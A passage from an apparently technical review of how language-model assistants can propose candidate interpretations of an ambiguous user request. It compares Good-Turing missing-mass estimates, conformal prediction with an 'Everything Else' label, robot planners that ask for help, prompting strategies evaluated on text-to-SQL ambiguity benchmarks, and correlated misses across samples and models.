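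The measure is the chance that a question with a missing answer gets a higher score than a question whose answer is present, so guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over 29 combinations of model and dataset:

| Score | Separation |
|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | 0.550 |
| Share of samples outside the most common answer | 0.585 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.649 |
| Disagreement among answers to the same rewording | 0.696 |
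| Detector trained on labelled cases | 0.780 |

Good-Turing did little better than guessing, and worse than a classifier that didn't use the samples. To catch 90% of the missing answers with it, a designer would have to flag every question. It probably did poorly because models often repeat a wrong answer many times, so no answer appears exactly once and the estimate is zero.

The trained detector combines 15 features, including the disagreement score and how often the model refuses to answer. It learned from questions with known answers for other models and datasets. It reached 0.751 even when its training excluded every model from the tested model's family. The samples therefore do contain signs of a missing answer, but the detector needed labelled cases to learn them.

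The test is an imperfect match for intents. Four of the six datasets contain factual questions, where the right answer is often missing because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The samples also weren't independent, since each group of ten shared a rewording, which may have hurt the Good-Turing estimate. But if a proposer repeats the obvious intent as consistently as these models repeat wrong answers, the estimate will be just as uninformative.

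### Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle

Conformal prediction methods return a set of answers, and they decide how large the set should be by using cases with known answers. The designer chooses how often the set should include the right answer, such as in 90% of cases. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, extend the idea to models that produce one sample at a time and may never produce the right answer. They call the model a "query oracle" and the method Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ). They tested it on questions with one right answer, but the same steps would apply to a model that proposes intents.

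CPQ first decides how many samples to draw for each request. It draws one at a time and merges answers with the same meaning. If $N_2$ answers have appeared exactly twice in $t$ draws, it estimates that one more draw would reduce the missing mass by

$$\frac{2N_2}{t^2}$$

The rule stops sampling when the estimated gain falls below a threshold. The designer uses part of the cases with known answers to set this threshold so that the average number of draws stays within a budget. In the example with A, B and C, no intent has appeared exactly twice after 20 draws, so the estimated gain is zero. Further sampling therefore appears pointless, and it would not help users who want D.

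Next, CPQ adds a label called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer not in the samples. A set that includes this label always counts as containing the right answer, but it is uninformative, so CPQ tries to use the label as rarely as possible. It gives each sampled answer a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and it gives "Everything Else" a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass. For the 20 draws, after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the scores are:

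| Label | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Everything Else | 0.05 | 1.95 |

The last step is calibration, which uses the remaining cases with known answers. Suppose there are 99. CPQ samples answers for each case and records the score of the right answer, or the score of "Everything Else" if the right answer isn't among the samples. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The set for a new request includes every label that scores at or below the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.7 would give a set of A and B, and a cut-off of 1.95 would give all three intents and "Everything Else".

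"Everything Else" gets a score of 2 minus the missing mass, which ranks it behind all the sampled answers. If the right answer is missing in nine or fewer of the 99 cases, the cut-off can't exceed 1, and the label is hardly ever needed. If it is missing in ten or more, CPQ has to add the label to some sets, starting with the requests that have the highest estimated missing mass.

### What the guarantee assumes

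Noorani and colleagues prove that, in at least 90% of new cases, the set will contain either the right answer or "Everything Else". This requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come at random from the same population. The guarantee holds even if the proposer doesn't generate answers as often as they are right and the Good-Turing estimates are badly wrong.

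Two other results in the paper assume that the proposer matches the true distribution. One is that the best way to divide a sampling budget between requests is to stop sampling each request when its expected gain falls below a common threshold. The other is that the scores above lead to the fewest uses of "Everything Else". With a real language model, both are sensible but unproven rules of thumb.

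A blind spot therefore makes the sets less useful, but the guarantee still holds. Suppose all 99 calibration users typed the same request and got the samples above, and 30 of them wanted D. Those 30 cases each have a score of 1.95, so the 90th smallest score is also 1.95, and every set includes "Everything Else". This shows that the assistant's list is incomplete for some users, but not which ones.

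### How often "Everything Else" appears

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with two earlier conformal methods, Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the "Everything Else" label to both. All three methods used the same average number of samples. The tasks were naming a shape from its drawing code, solving school-level word problems (GSM8K), and working out dates. The models were Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. The table shows how often each method's sets contained "Everything Else".

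| Task | Target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ's actual coverage was within about one point of the target on each task. Its advantage on shapes and word problems was large, though the figures varied considerably between random splits of the data. The low targets on two tasks also help, because with a target of 60%, a method can miss the right answer in 40% of cases before it needs "Everything Else".

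Azizi got much worse results from CPQ's calibration step, using a 90% target and a fixed 50 samples per question instead of CPQ's stopping rule. "Everything Else" appeared in 85% of sets on average, and in every set for 24 of the 29 model-dataset combinations. When the label appeared, the right answer was missing only 38% of the time, barely above the roughly 35% for all questions. Because the target allows 10% of cases to go uncovered, a perfect detector would have needed the label for only about a quarter of the questions. Azizi's trained detector needed it for 46%.

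These results are consistent with Good-Turing's weakness as a detector. If the estimated missing mass is near zero for many missing answers, their scores are close to 2, which pushes the cut-off so high that nearly every set includes the label. CPQ is probably most useful when the proposer rarely misses, or when its samples are visibly scattered in the cases it does miss. The hardest case for CPQ is a proposer that keeps repeating the obvious intent.

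### Coverage on average and coverage for each user

The guarantee holds on average over cases like the calibration cases. Suppose only 8% of users in the earlier example want D. About eight of the 99 calibration cases then have a missing intent, which is too few to raise the cut-off above 1. The assistant covers 92% of users and meets its target without using "Everything Else", but it misses every user who wants D.

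Calibrating separately for different groups of requests can help if the system can recognise the groups in advance. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would contain the right answer, then calibrated only on questions it classified as covered. Coverage was 74% in that group, compared with 65% for all questions in the same tests. Both figures fall short of the 90% target because the group still contained questions with missing answers and these sets had no "Everything Else" label. A designer could also separate requests about folders from requests about travel. But users who want D may type the same words as users who want A, so no grouping by request can guarantee coverage for users who want D.

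The calibration cases also have to resemble the cases that come later. A cut-off based on office workers' requests may fail for students, or for the same workers a year later if their habits change. And someone has to know the true intent in every calibration case, which raises the same problems with answer keys and matching rules.

### Conformal methods without the extra label

CPQ builds on the method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023). The system samples a response and discards it if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when its confidence in the whole set passes a threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of samples. The method uses cases with known answers to set the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence.

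The guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable response in a chosen share of new cases. For an ambiguous request, if any valid reading is acceptable, the guarantee covers only the easy "at least one found" measure. It covers the user's own intent only if the acceptable responses in each calibration case are those that match what that user wanted.

Without an "Everything Else" label, a high target may be out of reach. If too many calibration cases have no acceptable response among the samples, no choice of thresholds works. The method then either declines the task or falls back on a trivial answer, such as a set of all possible labels. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate this limit before setting a target. If $m$ of $n$ calibration cases have no right answer among the samples,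 the lowest error rate the method can promise is

$$\frac{m}{n+1}$$

With 20 such cases out of 100, the limit is 19.8%, so no method of choosing among the samples can guarantee 90% coverage. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) derives the same limit and notes that getting below it requires changing the number of samples, how the model generates them, or how the system combines answers.

This limit directly measures the proposer's miss rate. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, it would count users who want D, because it compares the samples with what people wanted. But it is an average, so it doesn't show for which requests the proposer missed the user's intent.

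### "An option not listed here"

Before CPQ, robot planners already had an explicit option for cases where the list was incomplete. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo around Google's PaLM 2 language model. The model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and a program adds a fifth, "E) an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter, and KnowNo keeps every option above a calibrated cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and if the right choice is E, the person says what the robot should do.

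Ren and colleagues calibrated the system on 400 cases with known answers. They wanted to be 99% sure that the particular 400 cases they collected would give the promised success rate, so they had to calibrate for a rate above the target, roughly 89% for a target of 85%.

In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot planned the right action in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. When it always took the most likely option without asking, it was right in 62% of trials. The guarantee assumes that the person helps faithfully, which may be optimistic if people accept an option that is only close to what they want.

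KnowNo scores option E using the model's own judgement that none of the four actions fits, while CPQ scores "Everything Else" using how often the samples repeat. The model's judgement can take into account what the missing action would have to achieve, so it may catch some misses that repetition conceals. But it can also be wrong. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, the model favoured the letters D and E regardless of their content. Calibration compensated by making the robot ask more often, in 86% of cases.

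Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, criticise the usual ways of scoring robots that offer people a set of options. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, the set counts as a success because it contains the right answer, even though including the apple makes the question a poor one. They therefore also measure how often the set contains exactly the valid options. This measure is stricter than coverage because it penalises extra options as well as missing ones.

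*CoFineLLM* (2025) has its robot choose from a known set of skills and objects instead of using open-ended proposals. Training reduces how often the robot asks for help. A fixed set of actions suits a robot that can only do a few things, but it isn't a complete list of what people might want.

*PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people over long periods, goes further than a "not listed" option in one of its prompts for comparison methods. The prompt instructs the model to ask "What is your true intent?" when the candidates are contradictory, don't fit what it knows about the person, or include none reliable enough to act on. An open question lets the person state any intent, including one missing from the list. If the candidates fit poorly, the system can also propose new ones before asking.

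Both kinds of question help only if the system asks them. If the proposer in the folder example had listed only deletion, normalising would have given that intent a probability of 1, and the assistant would have started deleting files without asking.

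## How the wording of the request changes recall

When repeated sampling keeps producing the same intents, a designer may do better by changing the prompt. If the model handles a missing intent correctly when asked about it directly, it only failed to list that intent, and different wording might bring it onto the list. If the model can't handle the intent at all, the designer probably needs a better model.

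### Three versions of one database request

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces SpecBridge, a test built to separate these two kinds of miss. Like AMBROSIA, it uses database questions, so it measures interpretations of a request and not people's broader goals. One request is for films' "average rental price per day". Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Both calculations are sensible, and a user who sees only the result can't tell which one produced it.

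Each test has three requests that differ in a single phrase. Two are specific, each asking for one of two interpretations, and the third is open because it fits both. All three use the same prompt, which asks the model for a main query, a brief statement of any important assumption that the request doesn't settle, and queries for other interpretations. A program then runs the main query and up to two alternatives.

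If a model answers a specific request for an interpretation incorrectly, that counts as a failure to compute. If it answers the specific request correctly but omits that interpretation when answering the open request, that counts as a failure to report. Raising the choice when the request has already settled it counts as a false alarm, so a model can't score well by offering alternatives for every request.

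The choices come from BIRD and Spider, two widely used sets of database questions. They include whether to count rows or distinct people, whether to return every tied row, and whether a cut-off includes the cut-off value itself. To find them, Xu and colleagues looked for questions that a model got wrong as worded but right from an exact description of the reference query, because the wording of some of these had left a choice open. A program then generated new queries on 12 databases, and Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the models tested, wrote sets of three requests, each set around one such choice. Two of the authors reviewed the 307 sets that passed automatic checks, without seeing the models' answers, and kept 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. The results use the 204 that also passed a check that real benchmark queries include both interpretations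 of that type of choice.

The sets probably over-represent choices that models handle badly, because the choices come from questions that models had failed. The prompt also includes an instruction not to invent alternatives, which may make the model more cautious than a proposer should be.

### What four models left out

The four models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They answered between 80% and 98% of the specific requests correctly. The main figure for the open requests counts only the sets in which the model had answered both specific requests correctly. Sonnet returned both interpretations in 58% of those sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The models therefore differed much more in how often they reported both interpretations than in their ability to compute them.

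In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone. When requests were specific, each model falsely called the tested choice open in at most one of 204 responses.

Models sometimes mentioned a choice between two interpretations without giving the query for the other one. Depending on the model, this happened in 10–65% of the sets where the model named the choice and could compute both interpretations. This warning helps a human reader, but a scorer can't weigh an interpretation that has no query.

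The models returned both interpretations more often when the wording of the request pointed to the choice. Nearly all the open requests about cut-offs gave a value "as the cutoff" or "threshold" without a word such as "above", and the models returned both interpretations in 115 of the 159 cases where they could compute both. When the choice was about ties, which a request for the top ten doesn't mention, Sonnet returned both in one of 22 sets, and no other model did so in more than one. Many everyday requests are probably closer to the requests about ties. For example, "Clean up this folder" doesn't mention a backup drive.

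When given the unambiguous version of an AMBROSIA question, the models computed 49–66% of the interpretations they had missed on the ambiguous one. This roughly agrees with the earlier estimate for GPT-5.4 at high effort, which implies that at least 64% of the interpretations it missed were never listed. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous question only 12–28% of the time.

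These choices can change an answer greatly. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. Counting every matching row gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Xu and colleagues found 664 BIRD questions that left such a choice open and had a valid second interpretation, which changed the answer to 156 of them. They also rescored the four models on 79 questions for which two authors judged both interpretations valid. Accepting either one raised accuracy from 25% to 57%, so many valid answers had been marked wrong because the answer key included only one interpretation.

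### Using an intent and thinking of it

Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that the models can use an intent once someone has named it. It doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the models "already hold the other interpretation" and lack only a step that shows it to the user. A specific request describes the missing interpretation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have generated it without that description. For example, almost any assistant could move old files to a backup drive if told to, but that doesn't mean it would generate that option when the user types "clean up this folder".

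Success on a direct request sets no lower limit on the proposal probability $p$. A model could compute an interpretation perfectly when asked, yet propose it in three draws out of ten, or in one out of a million. Both cases count as failures to report, but they need different remedies.

In some of SpecBridge's misses, the model had clearly identified the alternative, because its output named the choice and then gave only one query. For misses where the output doesn't mention the choice, a better test is to ask the model whether the request leaves a choice open, without revealing the choice. Xu and colleagues built a method around this question, and it recovered some of the missing interpretations but by no means all.

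The distinction matters even more for everyday intents, because most are easy to understand once someone states them, so nearly every miss would count as a failure to report. From that label, a designer could learn that a more capable model isn't strictly necessary, but not which prompt would get the current model to propose the intent.

### One answer, a list, or a decision first

The simplest change is to ask for more than one interpretation. Xu and colleagues tested 55 randomly chosen request sets, sampling five responses per set from each model with a prompt that asked only for a query. For every model, the five responses together contained both interpretations in at most 14 sets. When the prompt also asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single response per set from Sonnet contained both in 34.

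The paper's own method, Decide-then-answer, separates noticing that a request is ambiguous from answering it. One model call lists the interpretations, writing each as a complete request with exactly one meaning. If there is only one, a second call answers it. Otherwise each interpretation, up to four, gets its own call. A program then runs the resulting queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results. A more thorough version, Decide-then-search, adds two more calls when it finds more than one interpretation, one to list interpretations again and one to ask the model which are missing.

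The table compares the methods on 111 request sets and 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. The first number in each cell is full coverage on the open or ambiguous requests, and the second is precision on clear requests.

| Method | Sonnet, request sets | GPT-6 Sol, request sets | Sonnet, AMBROSIA | GPT-6 Sol, AMBROSIA | Calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0%, 98% | 0%, 83% | 10%, 65% | 9%, 65% | 1 |
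| One list | 58%, 95% | 42%, 83% | 29%, 49% | 20%, 61% | 1 |
| Three lists, pooled | 65%, 92% | 54%, 83% | 34%, 49% | 27%, 59% | 3 |
| List, then ask what is missing | 9%, 19% | 32%, 67% | 33%, 47% | 60%, 44% | 5–8 |
| Decide, then answer | 70%, 96% | 56%, 94% | 36%, 63% | 41%, 67% | about 3 |
| Decide, then search | 71%, 89% | 61%, 92% | 41%, 54% | 50%, 65% | 5–9 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that Decide-then-answer beats a single answer by 29 percentage points on AMBROSIA and 63 on the request sets. Most of that gain comes from allowing more than one answer. One query shouldn't be able to return two different interpretations, so the 9–10% that single answers score on AMBROSIA suggests the scoring is slightly generous.

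Three pooled lists are a fairer comparison for Decide-then-answer, because they need about the same number of calls. Averaged over the two models, Decide-then-answer has about 4 points more full coverage than pooled lists on the request sets and 8 points more on AMBROSIA. Its precision advantage is larger, roughly 8 and 11 points respectively. Deciding first therefore seems to help mainly by keeping bad alternatives out of the answers to clear requests.

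The earlier test of ten separate answers left open whether resampling would help more if each sample were itself a list. In this comparison, pooling three lists instead of using one raised full coverage by 6 to 12 points. Resampling a prompt that asks for alternatives therefore recovers some interpretations, but going from a single answer to one list produced a larger gain in every column.

The decision whether to search can also be wrong. On AMBROSIA, GPT-6 Sol found every interpretation for 54 of the 90 questions when it always listed interpretations and then asked what was missing, but for only 45 when it first decided whether to search. Such a mistake could be serious in a system that scores candidates, because if the first call finds only one meaning for "clean up this folder", the scorer has no alternatives to compare. A designer whose scorer has good evidence about the user might therefore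 accept lower precision and always search.

Precision matters more when a method shows its answers directly to a person. Xu and colleagues simulated users who each had one interpretation in mind and stated it in a second turn if the first response didn't include it. On AMBROSIA questions, one in five of which were ambiguous, Decide-then-answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, and 15 fewer than giving one answer. But the simulated users always recognised the interpretation they meant, and real people may not.

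### Asking what is missing

The fourth method in the table comes from *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*. Models tend to list the interpretations they prefer, and the method keeps that list and tries to add to it. In the original version, Llama 3.1 8B writes the first list. A second copy, trained as an "infilling" model, takes the question, the database and the list, and writes either the missing interpretations or a sentence stating that the list is complete. A larger coding model turns each interpretation into a query.

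To build the training examples, a program runs a query for every interpretation on the first list and compares the results with those of the reference queries. The infilling model learns to write the interpretations behind the reference queries that have no match. This method produced about 5,000 examples in the style of AmbiQT.

| Method | Full coverage, AmbiQT | Full coverage, AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
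| First list | 26.0% | 16.9% |
| First list, then self-correction | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| First list, then infilling | 53.2% | 18.8% |

Infilling doubled full coverage on AmbiQT but added only 2 points on AMBROSIA, where the ambiguities are different. When the infilling model trained on AMBROSIA instead, the pattern reversed, with full coverage reaching 30.5% on a held-out part of AMBROSIA and 30.0% on AmbiQT. The model seems to have learned mostly which kinds of interpretation its training data contained. The main difficulty in building an infilling model for everyday intents is collecting examples of the intents that the first list tends to omit.

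Faulty queries also limit these scores. The coding model reached only 49.0% full coverage when it used the human-written interpretations from AMBROSIA instead of generated ones.

Asking a model to review its own list is not a safe substitute for infilling. The self-correction step removed valid interpretations, and full coverage fell by about half on AmbiQT and by two thirds on AMBROSIA. Infilling only adds interpretations, so it can't reduce coverage. However, it leaves bad interpretations on the list, and *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* doesn't penalize them. For instance, the paper counts an unambiguous question as a success whenever the right query is among those returned.

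Xu and colleagues measured this drawback, though they appear to have used the method's prompts without the trained infilling model. On AMBROSIA, GPT-6 Sol reached 60% full coverage, the highest in that comparison, but fewer than half of its queries for clear questions were correct. Sonnet reached 33%, little more than with a single list. On the request sets, both models did worse with the method than with a single list, and Sonnet's full coverage fell to 9%.

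Details lost in restatement probably explain part of the difference between the two datasets. The method restates each interpretation as a short question. AMBROSIA's questions are already short, but the request sets involve calculations with three to six steps, so a short restatement can easily omit a filter or a formula.

A separate experiment, in which each model was told which interpretation to use, supports this explanation. Adding one clause with that interpretation to the otherwise unchanged request gave correct queries for 80.7% of 363 interpretations. Having the model rewrite the request with the method's prompt lowered that share by 8.5 percentage points. When a rewrite caused an error, it had usually kept the intended interpretation but lost something else from the request.

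However, a loss of 8.5 points per interpretation is far too small to explain Sonnet's fall from 58% to 9%, and the loss in that experiment was largest for Haiku and GPT-6 Luna. Sonnet may write shorter restatements when it has to write a whole list. It also made eight calls per request on the request sets, compared with 5.3 for GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that it listed more interpretations. Nobody has tested either explanation, so it is still unknown why the method suits one model and not the other.

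The result suggests that each candidate should keep the user's wording and add the interpretation to it, as in "Clean up this folder, by moving the old files to the backup drive." A paraphrase such as "back up old files" might lose which folder the user meant.

### Asking for a probability with each answer

Another framing asks the model to give a probability for each answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use prompts such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They argue that this counteracts a side effect of training on human preferences, in which the model learns to produce the kind of response people choose when comparing pairs.

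Their explanation is that people prefer typical text. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, the raters tended to favour the response that an untuned model found more probable. Suppose the reward for an answer is its real quality plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its original probability $q_i$, and suppose $\beta$ measures how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Among answers of equal quality, training then changes the probabilities to

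$$p_i \propto q_i^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 2, the probability of the rarest intent in the earlier temperature example falls from 0.001 to about 0.0000012, and it takes about 2.5 million draws to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Different prompts should then favour different kinds of typical output. A request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities produces a typical-looking distribution, which includes less typical jokes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. That claim also suggests asking a model to write out the alternatives instead of sampling it repeatedly to find them.

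The best-known results for this prompt measure variety. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request, based on how dissimilar the embeddings of the outputs are. Part of that gain comes simply from asking for a list. Human raters judged pairs of outputs on a scale from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
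|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement, while for poems and stories the probabilities seem to add more. Neither result measures recall, because creative writing has no set of correct answers to check against. A proposer could write five very different intents without including the user's.

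Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage with 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. Every method gives 100 responses. Asking for probabilities covered more of the correct answers than asking for a plain list, on average across the models, and nearly all the responses were still correct. This is evidence that the wording can recover valid answers, but the answers are well-known facts that the model doesn't have to infer from anything about a person.

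A plain list can already cover most of the valid answers to questions of this kind, which leaves little room for probabilities to improve coverage. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompted 18 open models to give as many valid answers as possible to 23 simple questions with fixed answer sets. With 50 answers per question, the best model covered 96.9% of the valid answers, and a model picked at random for each question covered 92.7%.

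Liu and colleagues also show that giving more distinct answers doesn't always mean better coverage on questions without a fixed answer set. Their coverage score adds up the quality of the distinct answers, as judged by another model. On prompts from real conversations, the best single model gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 and scored 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight gave only 38.8 distinct answers but raised the score to 33.0% because the answers were better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be more or less diverse than the target distribution, depending on the model and dataset.

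A prompt also can't bring out every answer a model's original training made available. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of tuned models with their pre-tuning versions, then gave the same probability prompt to the tuned and partly restored models. The partly restored models gave more varied answers and stayed accurate, so the prompt alone had left out some correct answers.

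For an assistant, the scorer's priors should reflect how often users want each thing, but the probabilities that the model writes may instead reflect how often each thing appears in text. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states, the average probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Text frequency can be a poor guide to what users want. People probably write about deleting temporary files far more often than about fixing a folder's permissions before a colleague opens it, regardless of which one a particular user wants.

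A designer can also prompt for unlikely answers directly, for example only those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this threshold increased diversity in the creative tasks. This could be an easy way to look for unusual intents, but it also makes far-fetched ones more likely, and the designer would have to check both against an answer key.

### Personas and the user's situation

A persona prompt asks the model to answer as a particular kind of person. A proposer could list what a student, an accountant and a photographer might each mean by "clean up this folder". This resembles the stratified decoding described earlier, with types of people in place of types of rule. It could improve recall if different kinds of people want different things and the model knows what each kind wants.

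Most of the evidence again concerns variety. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) selects or generates personas that differ from each other as much as possible, and finds that they widen the range of ideas in creative tasks such as thinking of uses for a tin can. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares ways of describing a demographic group in a persona. Giving a person's name or using an interview format generally produced more varied self-descriptions than other wordings, although two of the larger models didn't follow this pattern. More varied self-descriptions may still leave out the same wants.

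Many persona experiments also lack a proper baseline. *Principled Personas* (2025) reviews studies that used personas to improve performance and criticises several for not testing a condition without a persona, or for using a stronger model to process the persona responses. A fair test of recall would compare ten candidates, one from each of ten personas, with a list of ten from one request without a persona. Otherwise, any gain could come from having more candidates.

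Information about the actual user can make a rare intent likely. If the prompt includes the fact that a colleague will take over the project tomorrow, a proposer should be much more likely to suggest checking the folder's permissions. The same information may push other valid intents off the list. Recall across all the intents people may have when making the request could then fall even as coverage of this user's intent rises, so coverage is the right measure when the prompt includes such information.

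Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much missing information can lower accuracy. The four models correctly answered 49–74% of a held-out set of BIRD questions when given the original wording, and 96–100% when given an exact description of the reference query. That gap is an upper limit on the effect, since the description includes the columns and every step of the calculation, details that no user's background would reveal.

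How a system passes on a user's clarification also matters. On 85 other BIRD questions, a simulated user followed each question with one sentence that settled an open choice, such as whether to return every tied row. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol gave the intended answer 58.2% of the time when that sentence was appended to the unchanged question, and 47.6% of the time when the model first rewrote the question to include it.

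The prompts in these experiments state the detail that determines what the user wants, while background about a person only hints at it. To measure the effect of such hints, an experimenter could give a language model the same request with the user's real situation, with another user's situation, and with neither, asking for the same number of candidate intents each time. Checking whether each list includes an intent the user wrote down beforehand would show whether the right background helps or whether any extra detail does.

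## Why different samples and models miss the same intents

Rewording a prompt adds some missing intents to the list. A designer can also pool candidates from several samples, prompts or models, but how much this helps depends on whether the proposers miss the same cases. Two proposers that each miss 30% of cases might together miss none, or still miss 30%.

Two proposers' misses are correlated when a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely. This can happen between two samples from one prompt, two prompts to one model, or two different models.

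### How often two proposers miss together

Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the miss rates of two proposers. Score each case as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two sets of scores. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \rho\sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

If two miss rates are both 30% and the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A correlation of 0.6 between the misses adds 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 12.6 percentage points, which raises the joint miss rate to 21.6%.

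| Correlation | Both miss | Coverage of the pooled list | Gain from the second proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 91.0% | 21.0 points |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 14.7 points |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 78.4% | 8.4 points |
| 0.9 | 27.9% | 72.1% | 2.1 points |

When both proposers have the same miss rate $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, adding the second lowers the joint miss rate by $(1-\rho)\,m(1-m)$, so a correlation of 0.6 removes 60% of the benefit of an independent second model. A worse model can therefore be the better addition if its misses are less correlated with the first model's. If the first model misses 30% of cases, a second that misses half of all cases independently lowers the joint miss rate to 15%, while one that also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.6, lowers it only to about 22%.

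Correlation between single draws can make pooling look more promising than it is. If $q$ is the chance that one draw misses the intent in a given case, and $\bar q$ is its average over cases, the correlation between two draws from the same prompt is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}$$

In the earlier example where half the cases were impossible, $q$ is 0.8 or 1 and the correlation between two single draws is only 0.11. For two lists of twenty draws each, the same formula gives 0.98, because nearly all the remaining misses are in the impossible half. A designer should therefore measure the correlation between whole lists of the length the assistant will use.

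### Why more draws may not help

If all the samples for a request come from one distribution, and that distribution gives a true intent almost no probability, drawing more samples may not recover that intent. If the same kinds of intent are neglected across requests, the same kinds of user lose out repeatedly.

Repeated calls to a model with the same prompt and settings sample from the same distribution. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the effect on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities. Across questions, the errors of two draws from one model had a correlation of 0.906. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, the correlation was between −0.010 and 0.032. The draws therefore varied nearly independently around a shared wrong answer.

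In the same experiment, some models' runs used different versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six models. Changing the prompt apparently shifted the errors somewhat, but most of the variation remained.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives evidence that some outcomes have almost no probability. When the target was an even spread over several options, the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between options exceeded 14 on a natural-log scale, which makes the favoured option over a million times as likely as the other. With two options and a gap of exactly 14, it would take about 3.6 million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut that to about 3,300, still far too many for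 an assistant.

HypoSpace's 0% recovery of complex rules also supports this. But Chen and colleagues stress that poor coverage isn't inherent in language models, so a designer has to test whether a particular proposer neglects an intent.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* has the most useful design for testing the claim that the outcomes models neglect fall into recurring kinds. It counts a person's response as covered if at least one model response is close to it in meaning, and compares this coverage with that of an equally large sample of other people's responses. Five small open models covered an average of 35% of people's responses in a task about unusual uses for objects, 39% in a task about naming unrelated words, and 47% of passages of Harry Potter fan fiction. Other people's responses covered 88% to 90% in each task.

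The models' shortfall was largest among unusual responses. In the fan fiction, the passages that one model missed were more likely to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. If the same is true of intents, assistants would repeatedly fail people who want unusual things. The pattern may not carry over, though, because a story differs from a request for help and these models had at most 32 billion parameters.

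### Conventions in SpecBridge

SpecBridge provides evidence that bears more directly on intents. Xu and colleagues examined 61 request sets about ties or counting. Of the two interpretations, benchmark authors usually choose the conventional one, which leaves out extra tied rows or counts every matching row.

When a model's main answer matched one of the two interpretations, it matched the conventional one in 76–91% of cases, depending on the model. All four models would usually have failed a user who wanted the other interpretation. But the conventional interpretation also requires a simpler query, so we can't tell from these sets whether the models favored it because it was conventional or because its query was simpler.

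The preference reversed on BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, where 90 answers matched the alternative to the benchmark's reference and only 37 matched the reference. Since BIRD's references mostly follow the convention, the models were usually choosing the less conventional and more complex query. A preference for conventional or simple queries therefore can't explain both results. The wording and the task evidently matter, so a designer can't assume that a model will always neglect the same side of a choice.

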